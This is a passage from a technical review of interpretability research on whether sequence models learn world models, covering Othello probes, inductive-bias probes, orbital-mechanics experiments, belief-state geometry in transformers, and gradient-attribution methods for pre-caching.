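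The researchers also switched off only the neurons for one pattern, such as a particular diagonal that makes a move to H3 legal. For squares outside the central four-by-four block, this cut the move's probability to less than 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the positions where the pattern occurred. The same drop happened in 0.8 per cent of the positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The difference shows that the neurons are specific to their patterns. But in most positions the move kept much more of its probability, so the network must have other ways of predicting it. More than half the neurons in the layer also fit no short rule, and a separate study found circuits for flipping discs that don't work by such rules.

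Critics can fairly say that "world model" suggests something more unified than this. A person who knows Othello applies one capture rule everywhere on the board, whereas the network seems to have learned much of the rule separately for each place. Vafa and colleagues also found later that models that almost always play legally don't transfer their representation of the board to new tasks.

However, the architecture may leave little room for a more elegant method. A person updates the board after every move, but an eight-layer transformer can't perform 59 updates in sequence. A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post pointed out that it also can't look up the finished board from the previous move while it is working out the current one. The finished board exists only in a late layer, and earlier layers can't read from later ones, so only partly processed information from past moves reaches the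 calculation. Another commenter thought that a collection of rules that reinforce and correct one another might be close to the best method available to a network of this design.

The heuristics are therefore compatible with a board representation. The probes and edits test what information the network has and uses, while the studies of neurons examine how it computes that information. For random games, the loss nearly determines what information the network has and uses but allows many ways of computing it, so the local rules were harder to predict than the board representation.

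## Different boards that allow the same moves

If a network trained only to predict Othello moves distinguishes between two boards that allow exactly the same moves, it may represent more than its training objective requires. If it treats such boards alike, its representation of the board may be little more than a record of the legal moves.

Boards that allow the same moves now will usually allow different ones later, so the difference between them eventually affects the loss. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model which always gives positive probability to exactly the legal next tokens also generates exactly the legal sequences. A perfect predictor must therefore distinguish any two states that allow different continuations.

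A model can predict legal moves almost perfectly without tracking the board. "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" gives the example of a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs until all seven columns are full, so a move is legal unless its column is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the game and gives each column a probability of one seventh will suggest a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

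### Comparing what can follow

The 2024 paper therefore tests longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, the continuations the model accepts after only one sequence should be the ones that are allowed after only that sequence. A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above 0.01.

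Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on directions for random taxi routes in Manhattan. It chose a legal next turn almost every time, and a linear probe found the current intersection in 99 per cent of cases. They also compared the network's outputs after two routes to the same state. The network scored 100 per cent when they compared only the next turn, but 50 per cent when they compared longer continuations. The longer test is strict, since a single mismatch among 30 sampled continuations fails the pair. Still, a probe could read the location almost perfectly from a network whose later directions often depended on how the taxi had got there.

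The 2024 study used these tests to contrast the two Othello networks. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for treating the same board alike, and 0.99 and 1.00 on the two measures of telling different boards apart. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. These scores come from the networks' ordinary predictions, and they show that a network trained on enough random games can tell different boards apart when it continues play from them.

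### Fine-tuning on random labels

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network also relies on the board when it learns something new. A small data set never settles what to predict for unseen cases, so every learner has to favour some generalisations over others. That tendency is its inductive bias, and they call their test, which also produced the scores for the five-position line, an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it changes the network's weights. For Othello, the steps are:

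1. Give each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all move lists leading to the same board share a label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled move lists.
3. Use the fine-tuned copy to predict labels for other move lists.
4. Repeat this for 100 data sets, starting from the original network each time.

There is no correct label for a board that the copy never saw in fine-tuning, so the scores measure agreement between predictions instead of accuracy. Let $\phi(x)$ be the board that move list $x$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the prediction of the copy fine-tuned on data set $D$. Then

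$$\text{R-IB}=\Pr\left[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\right]$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-\Pr\left[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\right]$$

R-IB is the bias towards respecting the state, and D-IB is the bias towards distinguishing states. Suppose boards A and B allow the same moves, lists 1 and 2 lead to A, and list 3 leads to B. The table gives invented predictions from four fine-tuned copies of three networks.

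| What the network generalises by | List 1 (A) | List 2 (A) | List 3 (B) | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The legal moves | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The exact list of moves | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A D-IB of 0.5 is ideal here, because two independent random labels agree half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. After this rescaling, a network that generalises by the exact list of moves, or just guesses, gets a perfect D-IB, so neither score is very informative without the other.

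### The untrained transformer scores higher

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million Othello games. The top prediction of each was legal more than 99 per cent of the time. For comparison, they also fine-tuned untrained networks on the same random labels. (Mamba and Mamba-2 are recent designs that, like recurrent networks, carry a running state.)

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained |
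|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training made the transformer no better at treating identical boards alike and clearly worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues conclude that these networks don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks. But taken at face value, the scores also imply that a transformer with random weights is more inclined to generalise based on the board than one that has learned to play, which is hard to believe.

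The choice of test positions may explain part of this. Vafa and colleagues used 210 ten-move openings that contain the same ten moves in different orders, so that a network couldn't pass the test just by tracking which squares are occupied. But they also tested the shorter beginnings of these openings, which make up nine tenths of the inputs, and many of those differ in which squares are occupied. An untrained transformer preserves that information, so it may separate many of the boards without computing any captures. The test also covers only the first ten moves of the game, and only openings related to one randomly chosen board.

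Because the labels are random, the ideal learner in this test treats two boards that differ by one disc as no more alike than any other two boards. A network with an accurate record of every square would probably give similar boards similar labels. This lowers its D-IB, so a good representation of the board could make a network do worse on the test.

Such a representation should help with more natural properties of the board, and learning to predict moves did help with those. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to judge which colour has more discs. The transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time if it had first learned to predict moves and 75.4 per cent if it had not. The figures were 96.5 and 85.5 per cent for judging whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half. All five kinds of network did better on all three tasks after learning to predict moves. So this training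 taught the transformer something useful about the board that its R-IB and D-IB don't show.

Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better scores on their test also transfer better to these tasks. They combine the two scores into the ratio $\text{R-IB}/(1-\text{D-IB})$ and report correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, without saying whether they are positive or negative. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores for all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives almost the same numbers, but a higher ratio goes with a larger error on the new tasks, contrary to the paper's claim. The untrained simple recurrent network has by far the highest ratio, 22.8, and is one of the worst at transfer. These correlations therefore count against the test as a measure of how useful a network's representation is.

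The scores also depend on how much data the fine-tuning uses. With 10 labelled examples instead of 100, the trained transformer has an R-IB of 0.862 and a D-IB of 0.363. With 500 examples, its R-IB is 0.578 and its D-IB is 0.853. The number of fine-tuning steps matters much less for the transformer. Vafa and colleagues don't report the same variations for untrained networks, so it is unclear whether the comparison between trained and untrained networks would come out the same with different amounts of data or numbers of steps.

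### Splitting boards by their legal moves

The part of the study that bears most directly on surplus structure splits D-IB in two. One score covers pairs of different boards that allow the same moves, and the other covers pairs that allow different moves. If networks group boards by the next-token partition, the first score should be lower, and it was for every trained network:

| Network | Different boards, same legal moves | Different boards, different legal moves |
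|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

A network that recorded only the legal moves would score 0 in the first column. The transformer scores 0.458, so it does separate boards that it doesn't need to separate to predict the next move, though less reliably than other boards. This might be surplus structure, or it might be left over from the move list. Scores for untrained networks would help to decide, but Vafa and colleagues give none for this split.

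The gap between the columns is also weaker evidence than it looks, because boards that allow the same moves probably resemble each other in other ways too. For the walker on the five-position line, the three middle positions allow the same moves and are on average 1.3 steps apart, while pairs of positions that allow different moves are on average 2.3 steps apart. A network that represented the walker's position perfectly, as a point on a line, might therefore confuse the middle positions more often because they are closer together. The transformer scored 0.626 for the middle positions and 0.710 for the other pairs, which could be explained by either the shared moves or the shorter distances. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare pairs of states that allow the same moves with equally similar pairs that don't.

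Results from probes that leave the network unchanged are consistent with the split. Rofin and colleagues found that squares with no effect on the next legal moves are harder to decode from an Othello network than squares that do affect them, but can still be decoded above chance. They attribute the difference to the part of the training signal that comes directly from predicting the next move.

In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The predicted boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true boards. The researchers infer that a network often recovers just enough of the board to determine the legal moves.

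However, a board can count as wrong because of a single square. When Garg retested the original Othello network in October 2026, a linear probe classified 98.6 per cent of squares correctly as "mine", "theirs" or empty. If its errors were independent, it would get all 64 squares right in only $0.986^{64}\approx 41$ per cent of positions. Many of the remaining boards would have one or two wrong discs, and a wrong disc often makes no difference to the legal moves. The inference would be much stronger if the networks' boards preserved the legal moves more often than true boards with the same number of errors added at random, but that comparison is missing.

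### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment applies the same idea to physics. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and the planet and on the distance $r$ between them:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network predicted the planets' next positions from their earlier positions, recorded at regular intervals. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming each planet stays where it is.

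They then fine-tuned the network on 100 small data sets whose labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states. They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points, but it predicted the force at the other points poorly.

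Finally, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. A program then searched for a short formula that matched the network's predictions. The researchers ran the search on five samples of simulated systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five didn't contain the distance at all. When they replaced the network with a simple method that copies the force from the most similar known states, the search found the correct law every time.

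Vafa and colleagues write that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, so a more cautious reading is that its predictions don't follow any short formula and the search fits the noise in each sample.

A model can also fail a test of this kind even if it can state the law. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of them, without saying that the 10 values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor. All three could have stated Newton's law if asked, but they didn't apply it here.

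### Was the force there before fine-tuning?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the fine-tuning destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe on the network's activations without changing the network. On new orbits, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. After fine-tuning, the planet's speed and its distance from the sun were harder to find in the neurons that had changed most, while the star's mass was as easy to find as before.

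They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This plausibly explains the poor force predictions in our solar system, which has only one star. It explains the five false laws less well, because in that experiment Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 9,000 systems with a wide range of star masses. Internò and colleagues also used a learning rate five times the one that worked best for Vafa and colleagues, which may have made the damage worse.

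The evidence from the probe also has weaknesses. There was no comparison with an untrained network, whose random nonlinear layers might already make a quantity like $1/r^2$ easier to read than it is from raw positions. The formula that Internò and colleagues recovered from the probe contains a leftover sine term as well as a $1/r^2$ term. A simpler formula on their list, $1/(1/r+1.16)$, makes gravity grow stronger with distance.

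Their theory even suggests that such a result should be expected. For a network with prediction error $\varepsilon$, they derive a bound on how badly the best linear probe can do at predicting the change in a physical quantity:

$$\text{probe error}\;\le\;C_1\,\varepsilon+C_2\,K^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)+O(\Delta t^4)$$

Here $K$ measures how far the quantity is from being a linear function of the state $x$, and $\Delta t$ is the time step. If $K$ is small, a low loss is enough to make the quantity linearly decodable, so we would learn nothing new by finding it with a probe. Gravity is strongly nonlinear, so the bound guarantees much less for the force. The probe result is good evidence that the frozen network contained information about the force, but weak evidence that the network had learned Newton's law as a general rule, because Vafa and colleagues found that this information did not guide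 new learning.

### Kepler or Newton

The loss in the orbit experiment doesn't clearly require a network to represent the force. A network that can see many past positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue it, as Kepler would have done. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Kepler to Newton* by varying how many past positions a network could see.

Liu and colleagues first looked for faults in the original network. It had to learn a separate vector for each of 7,000 bins along each axis, and nothing in its design indicated which bins were neighbours. A linear probe on these vectors recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. They call this a "deal breaker", because the force depends on an accurate distance. That is probably too strong, since they probed only the vectors entering the network, and a network that predicts positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999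 must handle positions accurately somewhere.

In their own, simpler experiments, with one planet and a fixed star, they gave the networks coordinates as plain numbers and added noise to the inputs during training. Networks given 100 past positions encoded the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (an $R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). Networks given only two positions encoded the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The networks given 100 positions also made better predictions.

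The near-perfect force in the short-sighted networks follows almost directly from their task. If $x_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$ and $a_t$ its acceleration, then for short time steps

$$x_{t+1}-2x_t+x_{t-1}\approx a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The network receives $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$ and has to output $x_{t+1}$. The acceleration can be calculated from those three positions by addition and subtraction, and with it the force on a planet of known mass. A network that receives only two positions therefore can't predict the third accurately without computing the equivalent of the force. With 100 positions, it can use the ellipse of the orbit instead.

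## Hidden states that matter only for later tokens

Researchers had to argue about which hidden variables a good predictor needs for Othello and for orbits, but they can calculate them when a hidden Markov model produces the data. Such a model has a finite number of hidden states. It moves between them with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each move, and an observer sees only the tokens.

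Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process that repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. The hidden state is the position in the cycle. Someone who starts watching partway through has to infer it.

The observer's best estimate is a belief state $\eta$, a list with one probability for each hidden state. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that the model, when in state $i$, emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After token $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

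$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the observer starts with probability 1/3 for each place in the cycle and sees a 1. It was either the fixed 1 (probability 1/3) or a random bit that came out as 1 (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). The first is twice as likely, so the observer gives probability 2/3 to "a random bit comes next" and 1/3 to "the fixed 0 comes next". If the next token is a 0, it was either the random bit (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3) or the fixed 0 (1/3), so the observer is evenly split between them. The table compares this belief with two others.

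| Tokens so far | Belief that the next token is the fixed 0, the fixed 1, the random bit | Chance that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, chance that the one after is also 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three beliefs give the same probabilities for the next token but very different ones for the token after it. An observer who kept only the next-token probabilities could not tell the beliefs apart.

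A belief state is a sufficient statistic of the past, which means that the whole future can be predicted as well from it as from the tokens themselves. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove that the smallest summary that allows accurate prediction groups two pasts together exactly when they give the same probabilities for all futures. Shai and colleagues point out that in games such as Othello, the belief state corresponds to the board.

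### A fractal and an XOR

When a process has three hidden states, an observer's belief about the current state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. The belief state geometry is the arrangement of all the beliefs an observer can reach. In the first experiment by Shai and colleagues, the hidden process (called Mess3) stayed in its state 90 per cent of the time and moved to each of the other two 5 per cent of the time. It then emitted the letter for its new state (A, B or C) with probability 0.85. If the observer starts with equal probabilities, an A moves the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and a B after that moves it to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Each letter maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, so repeated updates produce a fractal of copies within copies.

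The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on ten-letter sequences and fitted a linear probe from the 64 numbers in its final layer to the three probabilities. The probe's output closely reproduced the fractal. In three controls:

- The fractal emerged gradually over training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.
- A probe fitted to 20 per cent of the sequences worked almost as well on the other 80 per cent.
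- When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the probe sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

The training checkpoints are the most useful of these, because a probe on a network that merely preserved its input would also do better with real labels than with shuffled ones.

However, none of the controls separates the belief from the output. In this process, the chance that the next letter is A is about $0.114+0.659\,\eta_A$, where $\eta_A$ is the probability of A's state, and the same holds for B and C. A weighted sum of the correct next-letter probabilities therefore gives the belief, so any good network's output must contain the information shown in the fractal. Strictly, the loss forces a linear form only for the logarithms of ratios between these probabilities, which are a smooth distortion of the same pattern.

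The second experiment avoids this problem. Its process emits two random bits and then their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. In three of its five hidden states (before the first bit, after a first bit of 0, and after a first bit of 1), the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer can reach 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction.

A linear probe could not recover these beliefs well from any single layer, including the final one, but it could when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all the layers into one vector. The distances between beliefs as represented in the network matched the distances between the true belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, and the distances between next-token predictions with an $R^2$ of only 0.31.

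The gap between 0.95 and 0.31 partly reflects the method, since the researchers fitted the probe to belief states. The linear probe's success is better evidence. No function of the next-token probabilities can separate two belief states that share those probabilities, so the network must represent something more. Joining the layers gave the probe more weights to fit, but the probe's error also fell during training as the network's loss fell, which is hard to explain if fitting the probe accounts for the whole result.

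### Surplus by one standard, expected by another

The current output does not need a belief that affects only later predictions, but that belief helps reduce the loss at later tokens. In a recurrent network, perfect prediction requires the hidden state to contain the full belief, just as it required all five positions of the walker on the line.

After the first random bit of the XOR process, a transformer's final layer can hold the same vector whether the bit was 0 or 1, because the right prediction is one half either way and the transformer can attend to the bit again at the next step. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Belief State Transformer* that a network can predict every next token perfectly even if the vector entering its output step is not a belief state. That fits the failure of the final-layer probe. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built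 by hand, which solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

So the loss didn't force the pattern that the probe found. Shai and colleagues still looked for it because, based on the theory of optimal prediction, they hypothesized that the information would be present somewhere across the layers. The beliefs include structure that isn't needed to predict the next token. This structure is useful for predicting the whole sequence, but a transformer could have stored it differently or recomputed it.

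A different objective can remove this freedom. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a transformer so that a second network can predict its next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token. They prove that if this prediction and next-token prediction are both perfect, the vector must be a belief state, because one could then generate the whole future from it, one token at a time, without looking back. Finding a belief state in such a network would therefore be much less informative.

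### Why it helps to predict the pattern first

Philosophers have long disputed whether a theory gains more support from a result it predicted than from one it was built to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person sees 99 coin flips, then recites them and predicts that the next will be heads. Another predicts all 100 flips in advance, and the first 99 predictions prove correct. Most people would trust the second person more about the last flip, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method. John Maynard Keynes held that the timing itself doesn't matter, only whether the hypothesis had grounds apart from the data it fits.

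Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher tests 20 variables on a network, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of passing a probing test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent, so an explanation based on a variable that passed has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6. If theory had specified a single variable beforehand, the ratio could be as high as 20. A belief state geometry is a demanding target of this second kind, because the theory fixes the position of every point before anyone examines the network.

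A precise prediction favors a theory over a rival only if the rival predicts something else. For the three-letter process, the hypothesis that the network represents only next-token probabilities implies the same fractal, so finding the fractal doesn't favor the theory over that hypothesis. For the XOR process, the next-token hypothesis predicts that the probe will fail, so the probe's success is strong evidence against it. The theory did not specify which layers would hold the beliefs, though, so the need to combine layers is a finding rather than a successful prediction.

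### How attention changes the pattern

Bayes' rule updates one belief at a time, but attention adds up contributions from all past tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what this does to the geometry in one-layer transformers trained on versions of the three-letter process. After attention, but before the MLP, the activations formed a different fractal. The researchers explain it by supposing that each past token shifts the belief independently of the others:

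$$r_d=\pi+\sum_{s\le d}(1-3x)^{d-s}\,(b_{z_s}-\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any tokens, $b_{z_s}$ is the belief that the token at position $s$ would produce on its own, and $x$ is the chance of moving to a particular other state. With $x=0.15$, a token's influence shrinks by a factor of 0.55 per step, so about 5 per cent remains after five steps. The MLP then transforms this approximate pattern into one close to the true belief geometry.

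The researchers saw the exponential decay in the attention weights before they derived it, so that part of the account came after the fact. But the formula also has consequences they had not built in. If $x$ is above one third, the factor $1-3x$ is negative, so a token's influence must change sign at every step. Attention weights can't be negative, so one attention head shouldn't be enough. As expected, networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse, and a second head fixed both problems.

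Even very long training may not produce exactly the ideal beliefs. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on the three-letter process for 10 million steps, ten times as long as in the original study. The probe's error fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. But in one network trained for 100 million steps, the error later rose and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was approaching a slightly different pattern that it could represent exactly, and passed close to the Bayesian pattern on the way. Farrugia-Roberts devised this simple explanation after the error had started to rise, and it correctly predicted the levelling off, though a simplified version did not fit the curve in detail.

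### Several hidden processes at once

When several hidden processes run at once, the loss does not determine whether a network tracks them jointly or separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five processes with three-dimensional hidden states into a single stream of tokens. A joint belief varies in $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only $5\times2=10$. About 10 dimensions explained 95 per cent of the variance in the trained network's activations, compared with the 135 that a joint representation would have needed.

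The output step favors separate beliefs. If the processes are independent, the probability of a token is a product of five probabilities, so its logarithm, which the final layer has to produce, is a sum. More surprisingly, networks also began with separate beliefs when the processes were not quite independent and this format made their predictions somewhat less accurate. In these experiments, each belief corresponded one-to-one with a next-token distribution for its process, so they don't test whether networks represent information that matters only for later tokens.

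*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to agents that respond to each other's actions. A linear probe recovered the beliefs about each of two agents with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one agent with that from another sequence moved the network's predictions about 98 per cent of the way to where they should have been, although the effect was weaker in some of the processes tested. With three to five agents in a ring, the number of dimensions grew in proportion to the number of agents, not exponentially.

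In another experiment, hiding one agent's actions raised the number of dimensions an ideal observer needed from 8 to about 22, because it could no longer keep its beliefs about the two agents separate. The trained networks needed 16 dimensions on average when both agents were visible and 27 when one was hidden. These numbers varied widely between runs, but they rose as predicted in all ten comparisons.

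### Beliefs in ordinary language models

All these networks were trained on the process under study. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six existing language models 20,000-token prompts generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. The language models had to learn each process from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the belief states, and the best $R^2$ for each combination of language model and process ranged from 0.83 to 0.99.

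Those scores make the evidence look stronger than it is. In one of the models, each probe took 4,096 activations as input but had only 1,000 training examples. Probes also scored surprisingly well on prompts in which every token was independent of the previous ones, presumably because the activations preserve recent tokens, and a probe can partly reconstruct a belief from them.

The comparison between processes is more informative. For each process, Balcells and colleagues calculated how much of the belief state a linear map can't recover from the next-token probabilities. They then measured how far the probe on the activations outperformed a probe on those probabilities. The two quantities were correlated, at 0.85 or more in most cases. For the three-letter process, the theory predicted no advantage, and there was none. A general tendency for probes to succeed would not produce this pattern.

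Changing the belief in the activations also moved the models' predictions towards those implied by the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not. But every belief includes a next-token prediction, which could explain the whole effect. When Balcells and colleagues changed only the part of the belief that doesn't affect the next-token prediction, the change carried through to later layers. They could not establish whether it affected predictions of later tokens.

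Beliefs are harder to find in ordinary text, where nobody knows the hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a group of latents can span a triangle, or a similar shape in more dimensions, just because each latent covers a different range of some shared variable. In that study, only one candidate group passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

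### Cases that the network never saw

The theory describes a perfect predictor of the training data. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) point out in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes via a Context-Invariant Mechanism* that the theory makes no prediction about cases that training leaves out. They trained 45 tiny transformers on groups of three tokens in random order, one for a cause and two for its effects. Each token could be "plus" or "minus", and each effect matched its cause with probability $p$. If $p$ is 0.8, one "plus" effect makes a "plus" cause 4 times as likely as a "minus" one, and two make it 16 times as likely.

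The researchers used three separate sets of symbols. In one set, the networks never had to predict the cause from both effects. Two networks could predict the training data equally well and still treat this case differently, so the ideal belief states don't determine what a network will do in it.

The trained networks generalised fairly well without storing the ideal belief. Before the cause appears, an ideal observer's belief about it can take five values: strongly or weakly plus, strongly or weakly minus, and neutral. The direction that carried the belief after attention took only three values, because attention averages the tokens, and the average of two "plus" effects is the same as one. The final normalisation step then separated strong beliefs from weak ones. It divides the activations by their overall size, which was smaller after two effects than after one, so the same value along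 that direction became larger.

For the unfamiliar combination, the activations shrank only 67 per cent as much as they did for the other symbol sets. The networks therefore gave too little weight to the second effect. Mohammadpour and Franke traced the shortfall to many small misalignments between the networks' components, which an analysis of the ideal predictor could not have anticipated.

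## Tracing a feature to the part of the loss that produced it

Because the loss adds up the errors at every position in a sequence, a network can learn features that don't help predict the next token. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of a language model reading "The Eiffel Tower". The model already retrieves facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". The location is useful only for predicting later words, if the text goes on to mention it. In training, the errors on those later words also change how the network processes the earlier ones.

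Rofin and colleagues developed a way to measure which errors produced a given feature. They call a feature useless for next-token prediction if some optimal predictor does not use it.

### Three routes for the training signal

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ using the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$, which records how the loss $L$ would change if each weight changed slightly. Let $L_j$ be the loss at position $j$, where the network predicts token $j+1$. To study a feature at position $i$ after layer $k$, Rofin and colleagues calculate the gradient of each $L_j$ twice. The first calculation is the usual one. The second treats the residual stream at that point, $r_i^k$, as a fixed list of numbers, so that no training signal can pass through it. With $L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}$ for the loss in the second calculation (sg is short for "stop gradient"), the full gradient is

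$$\nabla_\theta L=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta L_i-\nabla_\theta L_i^{\mathrm{sg}}}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\left(\nabla_\theta L_j-\nabla_\theta L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}\right)}_{\text{pre-cached}}+\underbrace{\sum_j\nabla_\theta L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}}_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct part comes from using $r_i^k$ to predict the next token. The pre-cached part comes from later positions that read from position $i$ through attention. The shared part bypasses $r_i^k$ but still affects the feature, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. A weight change that lowers the loss at position 30 also alters what the network computes at position 10.

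A network with a single weight, $\theta$, shows how the parts of the gradient add up, using made-up numbers. Position 1 computes $r=\theta$ and outputs it, where the correct output is 2. Position 2 reads $r$ through attention and outputs $\theta+r$, where the correct output is 5. The loss at each position is half the squared error. At $\theta=1$ the outputs are 1 and 2, so the errors are $-1$ and $-3$. The gradient of the total loss is $-7$. The error at position 1 contributes $-1$ (direct). The error at position 2 contributes $-3$ through $r$ (pre-cached) and another $-3$ through position 2's own use of $\theta$ (shared).

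To connect these parts to a feature, the method compares the network during training with the finished one. Let $w$ be the direction that a linear probe finds in the finished network, whose weights are $\theta^*$. The mismatch $R$ measures how far the feature still is from its final value, and the influence $I$ of a part $G$ of the gradient measures how strongly that part reduces the mismatch:

$$R(\theta)=\tfrac12\left(w\cdot r_i^k(\theta)-w\cdot r_i^k(\theta^*)\right)^2,\qquad I(G)=\nabla_\theta R\cdot G$$

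Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a positive influence means that this part brought the feature closer to its final form. The one-weight network ends up at $\theta^*=2.4$. If the feature is $r$ itself, then $\nabla_\theta R=1-2.4=-1.4$, and the influences are 1.4 for the direct part and 4.2 for each of the others. Although position 1 has its own target, its own error accounts for only a seventh of the combined influence. Summing each part's influence over all training steps gives its total.

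The method requires two training runs. The first produces the finished network and the probe directions, and the second repeats the first exactly, with the same starting weights and order of data, to measure the influences. Training twice takes too much compute for the method to be used on large language models.

### Pre-caching or breadcrumbs

Another method is to block part of the training signal and see what the network fails to learn. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) used this method to choose between two explanations of look-ahead, the finding that probes can often predict words several tokens ahead from the activations at one token. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the network computes features for later use even if they are irrelevant to predicting the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best predict the next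 token also happen to help later. In the paper's myopic training, later positions still read from earlier ones through attention, but gradients from their errors do not pass back to those earlier positions, which removes pre-caching.

Wu and colleagues first built a task that rewards pre-caching. Each position $n$ receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch. If the switch is off, the answer is $x_n$. If it is on, which happens with probability $p$, the answer is

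$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

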